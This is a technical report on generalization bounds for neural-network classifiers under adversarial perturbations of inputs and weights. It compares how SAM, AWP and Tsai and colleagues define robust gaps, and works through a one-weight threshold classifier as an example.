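# Generalization bounds under adversarial perturbations of inputs and model weights

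## Perturbed inputs, perturbed weights and the tools for bounding error

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on the data it learned from. Bounds under adversarial perturbation extend this guarantee to a model under attack. An attacker may alter the inputs, for instance by changing the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker may also alter the weights, which are the numbers set by training and stored in memory, or both inputs and weights. The subject grew out of a practical problem with networks, which can learn to withstand altered inputs on their training examples and still fail on altered new ones. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, point out that this gap between performance on training examples and on new ones is significantly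 larger for altered inputs than for clean ones.

The models here are classifiers, which take an input x, such as an image, and return one of K labels. A neural network multiplies the input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function to the result, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer multiplies that output by its own matrix, and so on until the last layer produces one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. The pairwise margin is one class's score minus another's, and a prediction changes when the originally predicted class's margin over another class drops below zero.

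### Risk and the ordinary gap

A loss ℓ(f_w(x), y) measures how poorly the output of the network f with weights w matches the true label y. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is an error rate. The 0-1 loss has no useful gradient, so training uses a smoother loss, usually cross-entropy. The theorems below assume a loss between 0 and 1, so they apply to error rates but not directly to cross-entropy, which has no upper limit.

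Suppose that all examples come independently from one unknown distribution. The standard population risk R(0,0) is the expected loss on a new example, and the sample risk R̂(0,0) is the average loss over the n training examples. The zeros mean that neither the inputs nor the weights are perturbed. The ordinary generalization gap is R(0,0) − R̂(0,0). For example, a network with 1% error on its training images and 6% on new ones has a gap of five percentage points. Only R̂ is directly observable during training, so a generalization bound uses it to bound R.

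### How far inputs and weights may move

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the attack into the definition of risk. They first fix a set of allowed perturbations, which stands for the attacker's power, and then count the loss at the worst member of that set. For images the usual choice is a ball in the ℓ∞ norm, where every coordinate may move by at most ε:

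|x′_j − x_j| ≤ ε for every j.

With ε = 8/255, a common setting, each pixel may shift by eight of the 255 steps of brightness. An ℓ2 ball instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can spend it on a few pixels. Writing B(x, ε) for the ball, the adversarial population risk for inputs is

R(ε,0) = E[ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of ℓ(f_w(x′), y) ],

and R̂(ε,0) is the same thing averaged over the training examples. Since the unaltered input lies in the ball, R(ε,0) is never below R(0,0). The ball is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Simple rotations also fool classifiers, and a rotated photograph will usually lie far outside any small ball around the original.

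Weights have two common perturbation sets. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, use an element-wise ball, in which every entry of a weight matrix may move by at most r:

|Ŵ_ij − W_ij| ≤ r for every i and j,

with a separate radius for each layer if one likes. The other set scales with the layer. If V_l is the change to the weights W_l of layer l, the constraint is

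‖V_l‖ ≤ r‖W_l‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Here r is a pure fraction, and r = 0.005 means half a percent of the layer's size. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) uses this relative ball for AWP, a training method that perturbs weights as well as inputs. The two radii are not interchangeable. In a layer with a million weights, an element-wise radius of 0.01 allows a total change of Euclidean length 10, which may be tiny or enormous depending on the layer.

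One argument for the relative version is that weights in different layers have different typical sizes. A better argument is that ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, so multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. For example, a network with one hidden unit and output w₂·ReLU(w₁x) outputs 1 when x = w₁ = w₂ = 1, and an element-wise change of 0.05 can raise this to 1.05 × 1.05, about 1.10. If the weights are rescaled to w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, the same element-wise radius allows 10.05 × 0.15, about 1.51. A relative radius of 5% allows 10.5 × 0.105, which is still about 1.10. The relative ball therefore assigns both versions the same robustness, as it should, because they compute the same function.

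This repair is incomplete because a ball sized by the norm of a whole layer does not compensate for rescaling a single hidden unit, which multiplies the unit's incoming weights and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor.

Perturbing the weights, unlike perturbing the inputs, also requires specifying whether the same perturbation applies to all examples or each example gets its own. The two choices lead to different robust gaps.

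### Why anyone perturbs weights

Some of the reasons involve hardware. Memory stores each weight as a string of bits, which can flip by accident, for example when a chip runs at low voltage to save energy. Attackers can also flip bits deliberately through fault injection, which corrupts stored values through the physical device. Quantization is a milder perturbation, in which engineers round weights to fewer bits so that a model uses less memory and power.

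The element-wise ball describes rounding almost exactly. A device that rounds to 256 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1 moves each weight by at most 1/255, so a guarantee at r = 0.004 covers every such rounding. The ball describes bit flips much less well, because flipping the leading bit can move one weight across half its range, far more than a small r allows, while leaving the others unchanged. A bound for small r is therefore weak evidence of safety against deliberate fault injection.

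Robustness to input changes does not imply robustness to weight changes either. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) report in a companion paper, *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, that when small networks for handwritten digits were trained against input attacks, they remained vulnerable to weight perturbations, sometimes more so than standard models.

The remaining reason to study weight perturbations is that a model's response to them may indicate how well it generalizes, even if nobody tampers with the weights. Training ends near a minimum of the training loss, and that minimum is flat if the loss barely rises when the weights change. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima generalize better because their weights can be specified with little precision, and a solution with a short description has less room to overfit.

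Rescaling is also a problem for sharpness measures. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any minimum with nonzero curvature can be rescaled to have arbitrarily large curvature while computing the same function. The rescaled network makes the same errors on new data, so raw sharpness alone cannot determine the generalization gap. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) extends the objection from the worst-case rise in loss to the average rise under random weight changes. However, for networks that fit their training data exactly, *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) finds that sharpness is a convex function of each unit's rescaling factor. Rescaling can increase sharpness without limit but can reduce it only so far, so flatness measures that fix the scale first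 remain possible.

### Adversarial training and the PGD attack

Adversarial training (AT) chooses weights to minimize the sample risk under attack:

min over w of (1/n) Σ_i max over x′_i in B(x_i, ε) of ℓ(f_w(x′_i), y_i).

The inner maximization represents an attacker who finds the most damaging version of each input for the current weights, and the outer minimization represents a trainer who chooses weights to reduce the resulting loss. In practice, the program searches for damaging inputs in each batch, then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights as though those inputs were the data. The formulation is appealing because a small inner maximum guarantees a small loss under every perturbation in the ball, including those no attacker has thought of yet.

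The guarantee requires the true maximum, and for a deep network that is hard to find. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). To see where it comes from, suppose for a moment that the loss were linear in the input, with gradient g. The best attack within an ℓ∞ ball would then move every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, and the loss would rise by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|). The fast gradient sign method does exactly this in a single jump. A real loss curves, so PGD takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

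x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x ℓ(f_w(x_t), y)) ).

Here α is the step size and Π projects the result back into the ball, which for an ℓ∞ ball means clipping each coordinate.

This example shows one step on three pixels with original values 100, 50 and 200, using the common settings ε = 8 and α = 2, all in units of 1/255. After a random start and a few steps, the values are 107, 48 and 200. The gradient there has signs plus, minus and plus, so the next step gives 109, 46 and 202. The first pixel must stay between 92 and 108, so the projection reduces it to 108 and leaves the other two unchanged. A typical training run repeats this step ten times per image. An attack on weights works the same way, but takes the gradient with respect to w and projects onto the weight ball.

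PGD does not always find the true maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. Later attacks did somewhat better. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports that, after plain adversarial training, one network kept 56.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 52.6% under AutoAttack, a collection of stronger attacks. Theorems concern the exact maximum, so robust error measured with PGD is a lower estimate of the robust error in the theorems.

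### Two theorems for bounding the gap

The oldest route to a bound asks how flexible the whole class of candidate functions is. Draw a random sign σ_i, plus or minus one with equal chance, for each training example. The Rademacher complexity of the class is

(1/n) E_σ[ sup over f of Σ_i σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) ],

the average degree to which some member of the class can line up its losses with pure noise. If the class holds a single function, the signs cancel and the complexity is 0. If it can produce any pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample, it can err exactly where the sign is plus, and the complexity is 1/2.

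With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every f in the class satisfies

R ≤ R̂ + 2 × complexity + 3√(log(2/δ)/2n).

The first term is the error on the training data. The second is added because f was chosen after seeing that data. The third accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. It shrinks as n grows and is the same for every network.

As an example, suppose a classifier chosen from 100 candidates has a sample error of 0.02, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. A standard inequality for a finite class of M functions bounds the complexity by √(2 log M / n), which is 0.030 here. The generalization bound is then 0.02 + 0.061 + 0.041, or about 0.12. A complexity of 1/2 would add 1 to the bound and make it vacuous. Deep networks come close to this because they can fit random labels. Useful bounds therefore restrict the class, typically by limiting the norms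 of the weight matrices, but even this may not be enough. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) evaluated the best Rademacher bounds of the time on ordinarily trained ReLU networks and found them vacuous.

The theorem also applies to attacks, because the maximum of a loss over a ball still lies between 0 and 1. As Yin and colleagues note, the same inequality holds with R(ε,0) and R̂(ε,0) in place of the clean risks. The difficult step is bounding the complexity, which is now that of the class of worst-case losses.

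PAC-Bayes bounds replace the class with two probability distributions over weights. One fixes the prior P before looking at the training data, and chooses Q afterwards, typically a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud around the trained weights. In the compact form that *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) gives for a bound by McAllester, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

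E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[R̂] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2n) + log(1/δ)) / (2n − 1) ).

The left side is the expected error on new data for weights drawn at random from Q. The first term on the right is the training error under the same random draw. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P and is zero when they are equal. The two logarithms add a small amount to the bound so that it holds with the chosen confidence.

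*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) applies a closely related bound to a toy case with 100 classifiers and a uniform prior. Choosing one classifier gives a divergence of log 100, about 4.6. With 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a lowest sample error of 0.26, the penalty is 0.062, so the error on new data is below 0.322 with probability 95%.

For networks the divergence has a formula that brings flatness back in. Let P be a Gaussian with centre w₀ and standard deviation σ in each of d weights, and Q one with centre w and standard deviation s. Then

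KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)[ s²/σ² + log(σ²/s²) − 1 ].

The first part increases with the distance the weights moved during training, and the second with how much narrower Q is than P. If s is half of σ, the second part adds about 0.32 per weight, or about 318,000 for a million weights, which is far too large for a useful bound with 55,000 training examples. At a flat minimum, however, s can stay close to σ without raising the training error, and the second part nearly disappears.

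Dziugaite and Roy used this on a two-class version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with n = 55,000. They centred the prior on the random initial weights and then searched for a broad Q that minimized the bound. For a network with about 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144, or roughly 0.01 per parameter, and the training error was 0.028 with weights drawn at random from Q. With δ = 0.05, the formula above gives a bound of 0.028 + 0.217, or about 0.245. Their sharper version of the theorem gave 0.161. The error on held-out images was 0.034, so the bound was loose by a factor of almost five, but it was below 1, which was new at the time. After training on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound became vacuous, as it should. These results concern random changes to the weights, and an adversary who picks the worst change of the same size can do far more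 damage.

The remaining approach, algorithmic stability, is based on the training procedure. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the resulting model's loss on any input. The expected generalization gap is then at most the largest such change, however rich the function class is.

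## What the robust generalization gap is measured against

Rademacher, PAC-Bayes and stability bounds all limit a population risk minus a sample risk, but papers on perturbed networks define these risks differently. Some include attacks in both risks and others in only one, yet all call the difference a generalization gap. Two papers can therefore report very different gaps for the same network and both be correct.

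| Gap | Population risk | Sample risk subtracted from it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | R(0,0) | R̂(0,0) |
| Input-robust | R(ε,0) | R̂(ε,0) |
| Weight-robust | R(0,r) | R̂(0,r) |
| Joint | R(ε,r) | R̂(ε,r) |
| Mixed | R(0,0) | R̂(0,r) |

Most work on adversarial examples uses the input-robust gap. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines it alongside the standard gap and illustrates its size with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images but only 47% on new ones. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference with squared loss instead of an error rate.

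Tsai and colleagues bound a version of the weight-robust gap. In a companion paper, they describe their study as the first, to their knowledge, of simultaneous adversarial changes to inputs and weights. AWP had perturbed both the year before, but only during training. The mixed gap comes from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low training loss.

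### Why the mixed gap can be negative

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, motivate SAM with a bound of the form

R(0,0) ≤ R̂(0,r) + a penalty that grows with ‖w‖²/r².

Their r is the Euclidean length of the change to all the weights together, so the perturbation set is neither the element-wise ball nor the layer-relative one. The left side is clean and the right side is not. Adding and subtracting R̂(0,0) shows what the difference between them contains:

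R(0,0) − R̂(0,r) = [R(0,0) − R̂(0,0)] − [R̂(0,r) − R̂(0,0)].

The first bracket is the standard gap. The second is the sample sharpness, which is how much the worst allowed weight change raises the average training loss. The sharpness is never negative, because the attacker may leave the weights unchanged. The mixed gap is therefore at most the standard gap, and is negative whenever the sharpness is larger than the standard gap.

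If the worst weight change raises the earlier network's training error from 1% to 8%, its sharpness is 7 percentage points. Its standard gap is 6 − 1 = 5 points, so its mixed gap is 5 − 7 = −2 points. The mixed gap is negative because the network's training error under the weight attack (8%) is higher than its test error without one (6%), so the negative value isn't evidence that the network generalizes unusually well.

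Rescaling a ReLU network, as Dinh and colleagues did, can lower the mixed gap without changing the function the network computes. If one layer is shrunk far enough, a weight change of length r can set all its weights to zero, and with ten equally common classes the training error under attack rises to about 90% or more. The mixed gap is then −84 points or lower. A low mixed gap is therefore not something to aim for, though this is not a flaw in SAM's bound, which becomes weaker as R̂(0,r) rises.

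Sharpness and the standard gap can also move in opposite directions without contrived rescaling. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, compared networks that all had zero training error, so each network's test error equaled its standard gap. A network trained by SAM on batches of 1,024 images reached a flatter minimum than one trained normally on batches of 128, but its test error on CIFAR-10 was higher, at 6.80% versus 6.17%.

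The weight-robust gap differs from the mixed gap by the sharpness on new data:

[R(0,r) − R̂(0,r)] − [R(0,0) − R̂(0,r)] = R(0,r) − R(0,0) ≥ 0.

If the worst weight change raises the example network's error on new images from 6% to 15%, its weight-robust gap is 15 − 8 = 7 points, nine more than the mixed gap. A theorem that bounds the weight-robust gap therefore also bounds the mixed gap. A bound on the mixed gap doesn't bound the weight-robust gap, so SAM's bound gives no guarantee for a model whose stored weights an attacker can alter after training.

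### One weight change for everyone, or one for each example

R(0,r) and R(ε,r) stay ambiguous until one fixes whether all examples share a weight change v. With V for the set of allowed weight changes, the two versions are

R_shared(ε,r) = max over v in V of E[ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of ℓ(f_(w+v)(x′), y) ],

R_each(ε,r) = E[ max over v in V and x′ in B(x, ε) of ℓ(f_(w+v)(x′), y) ].

Their sample versions are R̂_shared and R̂_each. A bit that flips in memory stays flipped for every later input, so the shared version describes most hardware faults. With the 0-1 loss, the per-example version is the fraction of inputs for which some allowed change makes the prediction wrong. A certificate for individual predictions has to control this fraction.

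The per-example risk R_each is always at least as large as the shared risk R_shared. For any fixed change v, the loss on each example is at most the loss under the change that is worst for that example. Averaging over examples shows that the average loss at v is at most R_each. This holds for every v, including the one that attains R_shared. For example, if there are two examples and two possible changes, and each change causes an error on a different example, the shared attacker causes one error and the per-example attacker causes two. The two risks are equal only if a single change is worst, or nearly worst, for every example.

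In a linear model with labels y = ±1 and score ⟨w, x⟩, the per-example attack has a closed form. A weight change of Euclidean length r can lower y⟨w, x⟩ by at most r‖x‖, a bound that Andriushchenko and Flammarion use in their analysis. The attacker achieves this maximum by moving the weights in the direction −yx. If the vectors yx for two examples point in different directions, no single weight change v of length r can achieve the maximum reduction for both.

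AWP uses the shared version. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* notes that the maximum over weights depends on all the examples, or at least on the batch, and concludes that the maximizations over inputs and weights are not exchangeable. In fact, the attacker can choose inputs and weights in either order without changing the risk, because both choices raise the same average. The risk changes when the maximum over weights moves inside the average, which turns R_shared into R_each.

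In practice SAM lies between the two. Foret and colleagues split the examples into groups of m and allow one weight change per group, so m = n gives the shared risk and m = 1 the per-example risk. Splitting a group can only raise the risk, by the same argument as before. Their CIFAR runs divided batches of 256 images among eight processors, each computing its own change from 32 images. *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2025) describes this as the typical implementation on several processors, since it avoids synchronizing the perturbation at every step. Setting m = 1 takes a lot of computation and memory. According to *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (2021), a batch of N examples then needs 2N forward and 2N backward passes, and each example needs its own copy of the model.

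The group size m has a large effect on the trained network. Foret and colleagues found that a smaller m tended to give lower test error, and that sharpness computed with a smaller m predicted the standard gap better. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with no weight perturbation, random perturbations, one change for the whole training set, and one change per 128 images. Only the last improved test error substantially. At any given weights, using one change per 128 images also gives the highest perturbed sample risk of the four, so SAM's bound, computed with that risk, gives the weakest guarantee for the method with the lowest test error.

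Measured values are also only approximate, because nobody computes these maxima exactly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the sharpness found by one gradient step with that found by 100 steps. The single step fell further short as m grew, by a factor of up to ten at m = 1,024 for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. An attack with few steps therefore understates the shared risk more than the per-example risk, and exaggerates the difference between them.

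### A classifier with one weight

We can compute every gap exactly for a simple classifier on a line. Let x be uniform on [−1, 1] and let its label be its sign. The classifier has a single weight, the threshold, and predicts "plus" for any input above it. Training on two points, 0.5 and −0.5, has put the threshold at 0, so the clean risk is 0. The attacker may move an input by up to ε = 0.05 and the threshold by up to r = 0.08.

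Together, the two perturbations reach only 0.13, far short of the training points, so every sample risk is 0 and each gap equals its population risk.

An input attack succeeds when x lies within 0.05 of the threshold. This interval has length 0.10 out of a total of 2, so R(ε,0) = 0.05. A threshold shift shared by all inputs can only go in one direction. Moving the threshold right to 0.08 misclassifies the inputs between 0 and 0.08, for a risk of 0.04, and moving it left to −0.08 gives the same risk. An attacker who can choose a different shift for each example moves the threshold right for positive inputs and left for negative ones, which doubles the risk to 0.08.

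For the joint attack, the shared attacker puts the threshold at 0.08 and pushes positive inputs down by 0.05. This misclassifies everything between 0 and 0.13, for a risk of 0.065. The negative inputs are now safe, since they would have to climb past 0.08. The per-example attacker gets every input within 0.13 of zero, for a risk of 0.13. In general the joint risks (for small radii) are

R_shared(ε,r) = max( ε, (ε + r)/2 ) and R_each(ε,r) = ε + r.

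A shared threshold shift smaller than ε does not strengthen the input attack, because it protects one negative input for every positive input it exposes. A shift chosen separately for each example adds its full size to the input perturbation.

If the training points are instead at 0.1 and −0.1, neither attack alone can cause an error, but the joint attack can. With the threshold at 0.08, the attacker pushes the positive point from 0.1 to 0.05 and the classifier gets it wrong, so the shared sample risk is 1/2. The per-example attacker can cause errors on both points, for a sample risk of 1.

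| Gap | Training points at ±0.5 | Training points at ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 0 |
| Input-robust | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weight-robust, shared | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight-robust, per-example | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Joint, shared | 0.065 | −0.435 |
| Joint, per-example | 0.13 | −0.87 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0 |

Both columns use the same classifier, with the same risks on new data, and differ only in the sample. If the points were at ±0.07, the threshold shift alone would cause one of them to be misclassified, and the mixed gap (with a shared shift) would also drop to −0.5.

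Two points so close to the threshold are bad luck, but the gaps can also be averaged over random samples. If the classifier stays fixed, the per-example gap averages exactly 0, because the sample risk is an average of independent terms, each with the population risk as its expectation. The shared gap averages 0 or less, because the attacker chooses v after seeing the sample and the expected maximum of several averages is at least the maximum of their expectations. For the threshold shift of 0.08 and two random training points, the shared sample risk averages about 0.078, nearly twice the population risk of 0.04, because with so few points the attacker can almost always pick the more harmful direction.

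A shared gap thus mixes two kinds of overfitting. Fitting the weights to the sample tends to raise the gap, while fitting the perturbation to the same sample lowers it. The second effect fades as n grows, but on small samples it alone can make a shared gap look reassuringly small.

### How Tsai and colleagues compare their gap with SAM's and AWP's

Tsai and colleagues compare their bound with those of SAM and AWP in a short discussion and a table in the appendix. They object that the other two do not measure a gap between adversarial risks under weight perturbation. The table below gives their classification alongside what each bound contains in this report's notation. For SAM and AWP, the table shows the sample side after the last step of each argument, which replaces random weight noise with the worst-case weight change.

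| Bound | Classification by Tsai and colleagues | Population side | Sample side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | Robust setting, against weights | Clean inputs, worst weights for each example | Margin test that overestimates R̂_each(0,r) |
| AWP | Robust setting, against inputs | Adversarial inputs, Gaussian weight noise | R̂_shared(ε,r) |
| SAM | Standard setting, no robustness | R(0,0) | R̂_shared(0,r) |

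SAM's bound is on the clean population risk, but it assumes that adding Gaussian noise to the weights does not lower that risk. Foret and colleagues expect this to hold for the final trained weights but not for all weights.

Their account of AWP is less accurate. The discussion says that AWP compares the population risk with a sample risk under Gaussian perturbation, and contrasts this with their own gap between adversarial risks. A reader would conclude that AWP's population risk is not adversarial. In the bound that *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* gives, however, the population side is

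E_u[ R(ε,0) at the weights w + u ], with u Gaussian,

which includes the worst input within ε of every new example. It is adversarial in the inputs and random in the weights. The appendix table does mark the adversarial inputs, but writes AWP's perturbed weights with the same symbols as the worst-case weights in the authors' own row, and so hides the difference that supports their objection. Because its weight noise is random, AWP's bound indeed gives little protection against an attacker who picks the weights.

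AWP also uses "robust generalization gap" loosely, for two different quantities. Its experiments measure the gap as R(ε,0) − R̂(ε,0), with the trained weights in both terms, while its theory uses noisy weights in the population term. An upper bound on the second quantity also bounds the first only if the noise does not lower the robust population risk. SAM's theorem includes an explicit assumption of this kind, but the AWP analysis moves from one quantity to the other without stating one.

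The bound of Tsai and colleagues has a similar weakness in its sample term. Instead of the exact worst-case loss, it uses S, the share of training examples whose margin is at most κ plus an upper limit on the damage the weight change can do. Since S is at least R̂_each(0,r), the difference R_each(0,r) − S is at most the true gap, so an upper limit on this difference does not limit the gap.

The threshold classifier shows how much the difference that the theorem bounds can differ from the true weight-robust gap. Let the score be x minus the threshold, so that each margin is the distance to 0 and the damage is at most 0.08, and take κ = 0.05. Training points at ±0.1 fail the test because 0.1 is less than 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13, so S = 1, although no allowed threshold shift misclassifies either point. The theorem therefore bounds a difference of 0.08 − 1 = −0.92, while the true gap is 0.08. Xiao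 and colleagues raise this objection to earlier input-attack bounds that replace the adversarial loss with a more convenient one. Such theorems still bound the population risk, which is what a user of the model cares about, but they don't explain the robust gap that experimenters measure.

Tsai and colleagues also call their way of evaluating the maximum exact and those of SAM and AWP inexact. It would be more precise to say that the two approaches err in opposite directions. Propagating the perturbation's effect through the layers gives an upper bound on the worst loss, whereas a gradient attack finds one bad perturbation, which gives a lower bound.

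### Which gaps can be compared

Two gaps are comparable if they use the same loss, the same perturbation sets and radii, and the same choice between shared and per-example weight changes, on both sides of the subtraction. SAM's mixed gap fails this test against each of the robust gaps. A joint gap and an input-robust gap fail it against each other, even for one network, because

joint gap − input-robust gap = [R(ε,r) − R(ε,0)] − [R̂(ε,r) − R̂(ε,0)].

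The right side is the increase in loss from perturbed weights on new data minus the increase on training data, and it can be positive or negative. In the threshold example, with a separate shift for each data point, it is 0.08 when the training points are at ±0.5 and −0.92 when they are at ±0.1.

Risks are better behaved, since giving the attacker more options can only raise them. R(ε,r) is at least R(ε,0) and R(0,r), and each of these is at least R(0,0). If a theorem shows that R(ε,r) is at most R̂(ε,r) + B, then R̂(ε,r) + B caps all four risks. But B does not cap the other gaps. What follows for the input-robust gap is only

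R(ε,0) − R̂(ε,0) ≤ B + [R̂(ε,r) − R̂(ε,0)],

where the bracket is the sample sharpness under input attack.

The measured gap also depends on attack strength, because it is off by the difference between the error PGD misses on new data and the error it misses on training data. If PGD misses four points of error on new images and one point on training images, the measured gap is three points too small. Comparing two measured gaps therefore also requires attacks of equal strength.

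A correctly measured gap does not determine the risk, which is the gap plus the sample risk. If the threshold in the example is moved to −5, the classifier labels every input "plus". With training points at ±0.5 or ±0.1, it gets one of the two wrong whatever the attacker does, and it gets half of all new inputs wrong. All seven gaps are therefore 0, although every risk is 0.5. The sensible threshold at 0 has a joint gap of up to 0.13 with the original sample, but its risk is also at most 0.13.

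More and colleagues prove a related fact about noisy labels. Suppose that a model's output changes by at most L times the change in its input, and that even the best possible predictor has an expected squared error of σ². Then

R(ε,0) − R̂(ε,0) ≥ σ² − ( √R̂(0,0) + Lε )².

Moving an input by ε changes the output by at most Lε, so the robust sample risk is at most (√r + Lε)², where r is the clean sample risk. The robust population risk is at least the clean population risk, which is at least σ². The gap is therefore at least σ² − (√r + Lε)². With σ² = 0.25, L = 2, ε = 0.05 and r = 0.04, this lower bound is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. If r is 0.25 instead, the lower bound is negative and the theorem doesn't guarantee a gap. The robust population risk is at least 0.25 in both cases, so fitting the sample less closely can remove the guaranteed gap without making the model better on new data.

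Adversarial training shows the same pattern. When *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* compared five training methods on CIFAR-10, early stopping gave the smallest robust gap but not the highest robust accuracy on new images. It ended training when robust accuracy on the training images was only about 60%, about 20 points lower than at the end of a full run.

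## How far joint perturbations can move a network's output

Every robust risk contains a maximum over inputs, weights or both, which is hard to compute for a deep network. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2017 proof that, unless P = NP, no fast exact method exists for ReLU networks. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reports that the problem remains hard when the weights are noisy. Theorems therefore replace the maximum with an upper bound on how far the perturbations can move a pairwise margin. If the bound is smaller than the clean margin, no allowed perturbation can reverse the order of those two classes.

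### An error that starts in one layer

Let z_k be the output of layer k in a network of L layers, with z_0 = x. Suppose an attacker changes only the weights of layer N, each by at most r. Layer N still receives the same input, z_(N−1), and each of its units computes a weighted sum of that input's entries. The attacker can shift this sum by up to r‖z_(N−1)‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The ReLU cannot enlarge the shift, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart.

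The next layer can enlarge it. A unit with weights 2 and −1 turns errors of 0.1 and −0.1 into an error of 0.3. In general, a layer multiplies the largest error by at most ‖W‖_∞, the largest sum of absolute weights in any of its rows. The margin at the end is the inner product of z_(L−1) with a, the difference between the two classes' rows in the last layer. Multiplying these factors gives Theorem 1 of Tsai and colleagues:

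change in margin ≤ r‖z_(N−1)‖₁ · ‖W_(N+1)‖_∞ ⋯ ‖W_(L−1)‖_∞ · ‖a‖₁.

If the attacker changes the last layer instead, the limit is 2r‖z_(L−1)‖₁. The factor of 2 appears because the attacker can move the two classes' rows in opposite directions.

A convolution is a matrix multiplication, so the argument also applies to convolutional networks. Tsai and colleagues' version lets every entry of the matrix change, including the many that a convolution fixes at zero, so it allows for changes that no attack on the filter could produce.

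### Errors from every layer

When the attacker changes all the layers, layer k may receive inputs that the earlier changes have already enlarged. Let Z_k be the largest value that ‖z_k‖₁ can take under the allowed changes, with Z_0 = ‖x‖₁. Adding up the error that each layer introduces gives

change in margin ≤ Σ_(k<L) r_k Z_(k−1) · ‖W_(k+1)‖_∞ ⋯ ‖W_(L−1)‖_∞ · ‖a‖₁ + 2r_L Z_(L−1).

This is the form of Theorem 2 in Tsai and colleagues. Theorem 3 keeps only the terms for the layers that the attacker can reach. (The paper defines the norms in these two theorems with column sums, but its proofs use row sums, which are the correct choice.)

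The formula is sound, but the paper's method for computing Z is not. Tsai and colleagues raise every weight by its full radius, except in the first layer, where each weight moves in the direction of its input's sign. They argue that this maximizes ‖z_k‖₁ because ReLU outputs are never negative. But a later weight may be negative, and then a larger output from one layer makes the next layer's output smaller.

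A small network shows that Theorem 2 fails as written. Suppose the input is x = 1, two first-layer units each have weight 1, a single second-layer unit has weights 1 and −1, the two classes have identical output weights, and every radius is 0.1. Raising every weight by 0.1 makes both first-layer outputs 1.1 and the second-layer output 1.1 × 1.1 − 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.22, so the theorem bounds the change in margin by 2 × 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.044. But an attacker who lowers the second first-layer weight to 0.9 gets a second-layer output of 1.1 × 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.40 and can change the margin by 0.08.

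One repair is to compute Z with |W| + r instead of W + r. The limit becomes 0.484, which is valid but six times the true value. Interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest possible value of every unit, limits the second-layer output to at most 0.40 and so gives the true value, 0.08. The single-layer theorem, on which the main generalization theorem of Tsai and colleagues builds, needs no repair.

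### Moving inputs and weights together

Their companion paper adds an input attack. The reason for a product term is already visible in one layer. If the attacker adds V to the weights W and δ to the input x, the layer computes

(W + V)(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ + Vx + Vδ.

Wδ is the effect of the input attack and Vx the effect of the weight attack. Vδ appears only when the attacker changes both.

The proof in Tsai and colleagues follows the same split. It first changes the weights while the input stays clean, which costs at most the weight-only limit. It then moves the input through the network with the changed weights already in place. A row of d weights that may each grow by r has an absolute sum of at most ‖W‖_∞ + dr, so the changed layer can amplify the input error more than the original layer could. For an attack on the input and the first layer, their joint Theorem 1 gives

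change in margin ≤ ‖a‖₁ · ‖W_2‖_∞ ⋯ ‖W_(L−1)‖_∞ · ( ε‖W_1‖_∞ + r‖x‖₁ + dεr ),

where d is the number of inputs. The three parts in the bracket are the input term, the weight term and the product term.

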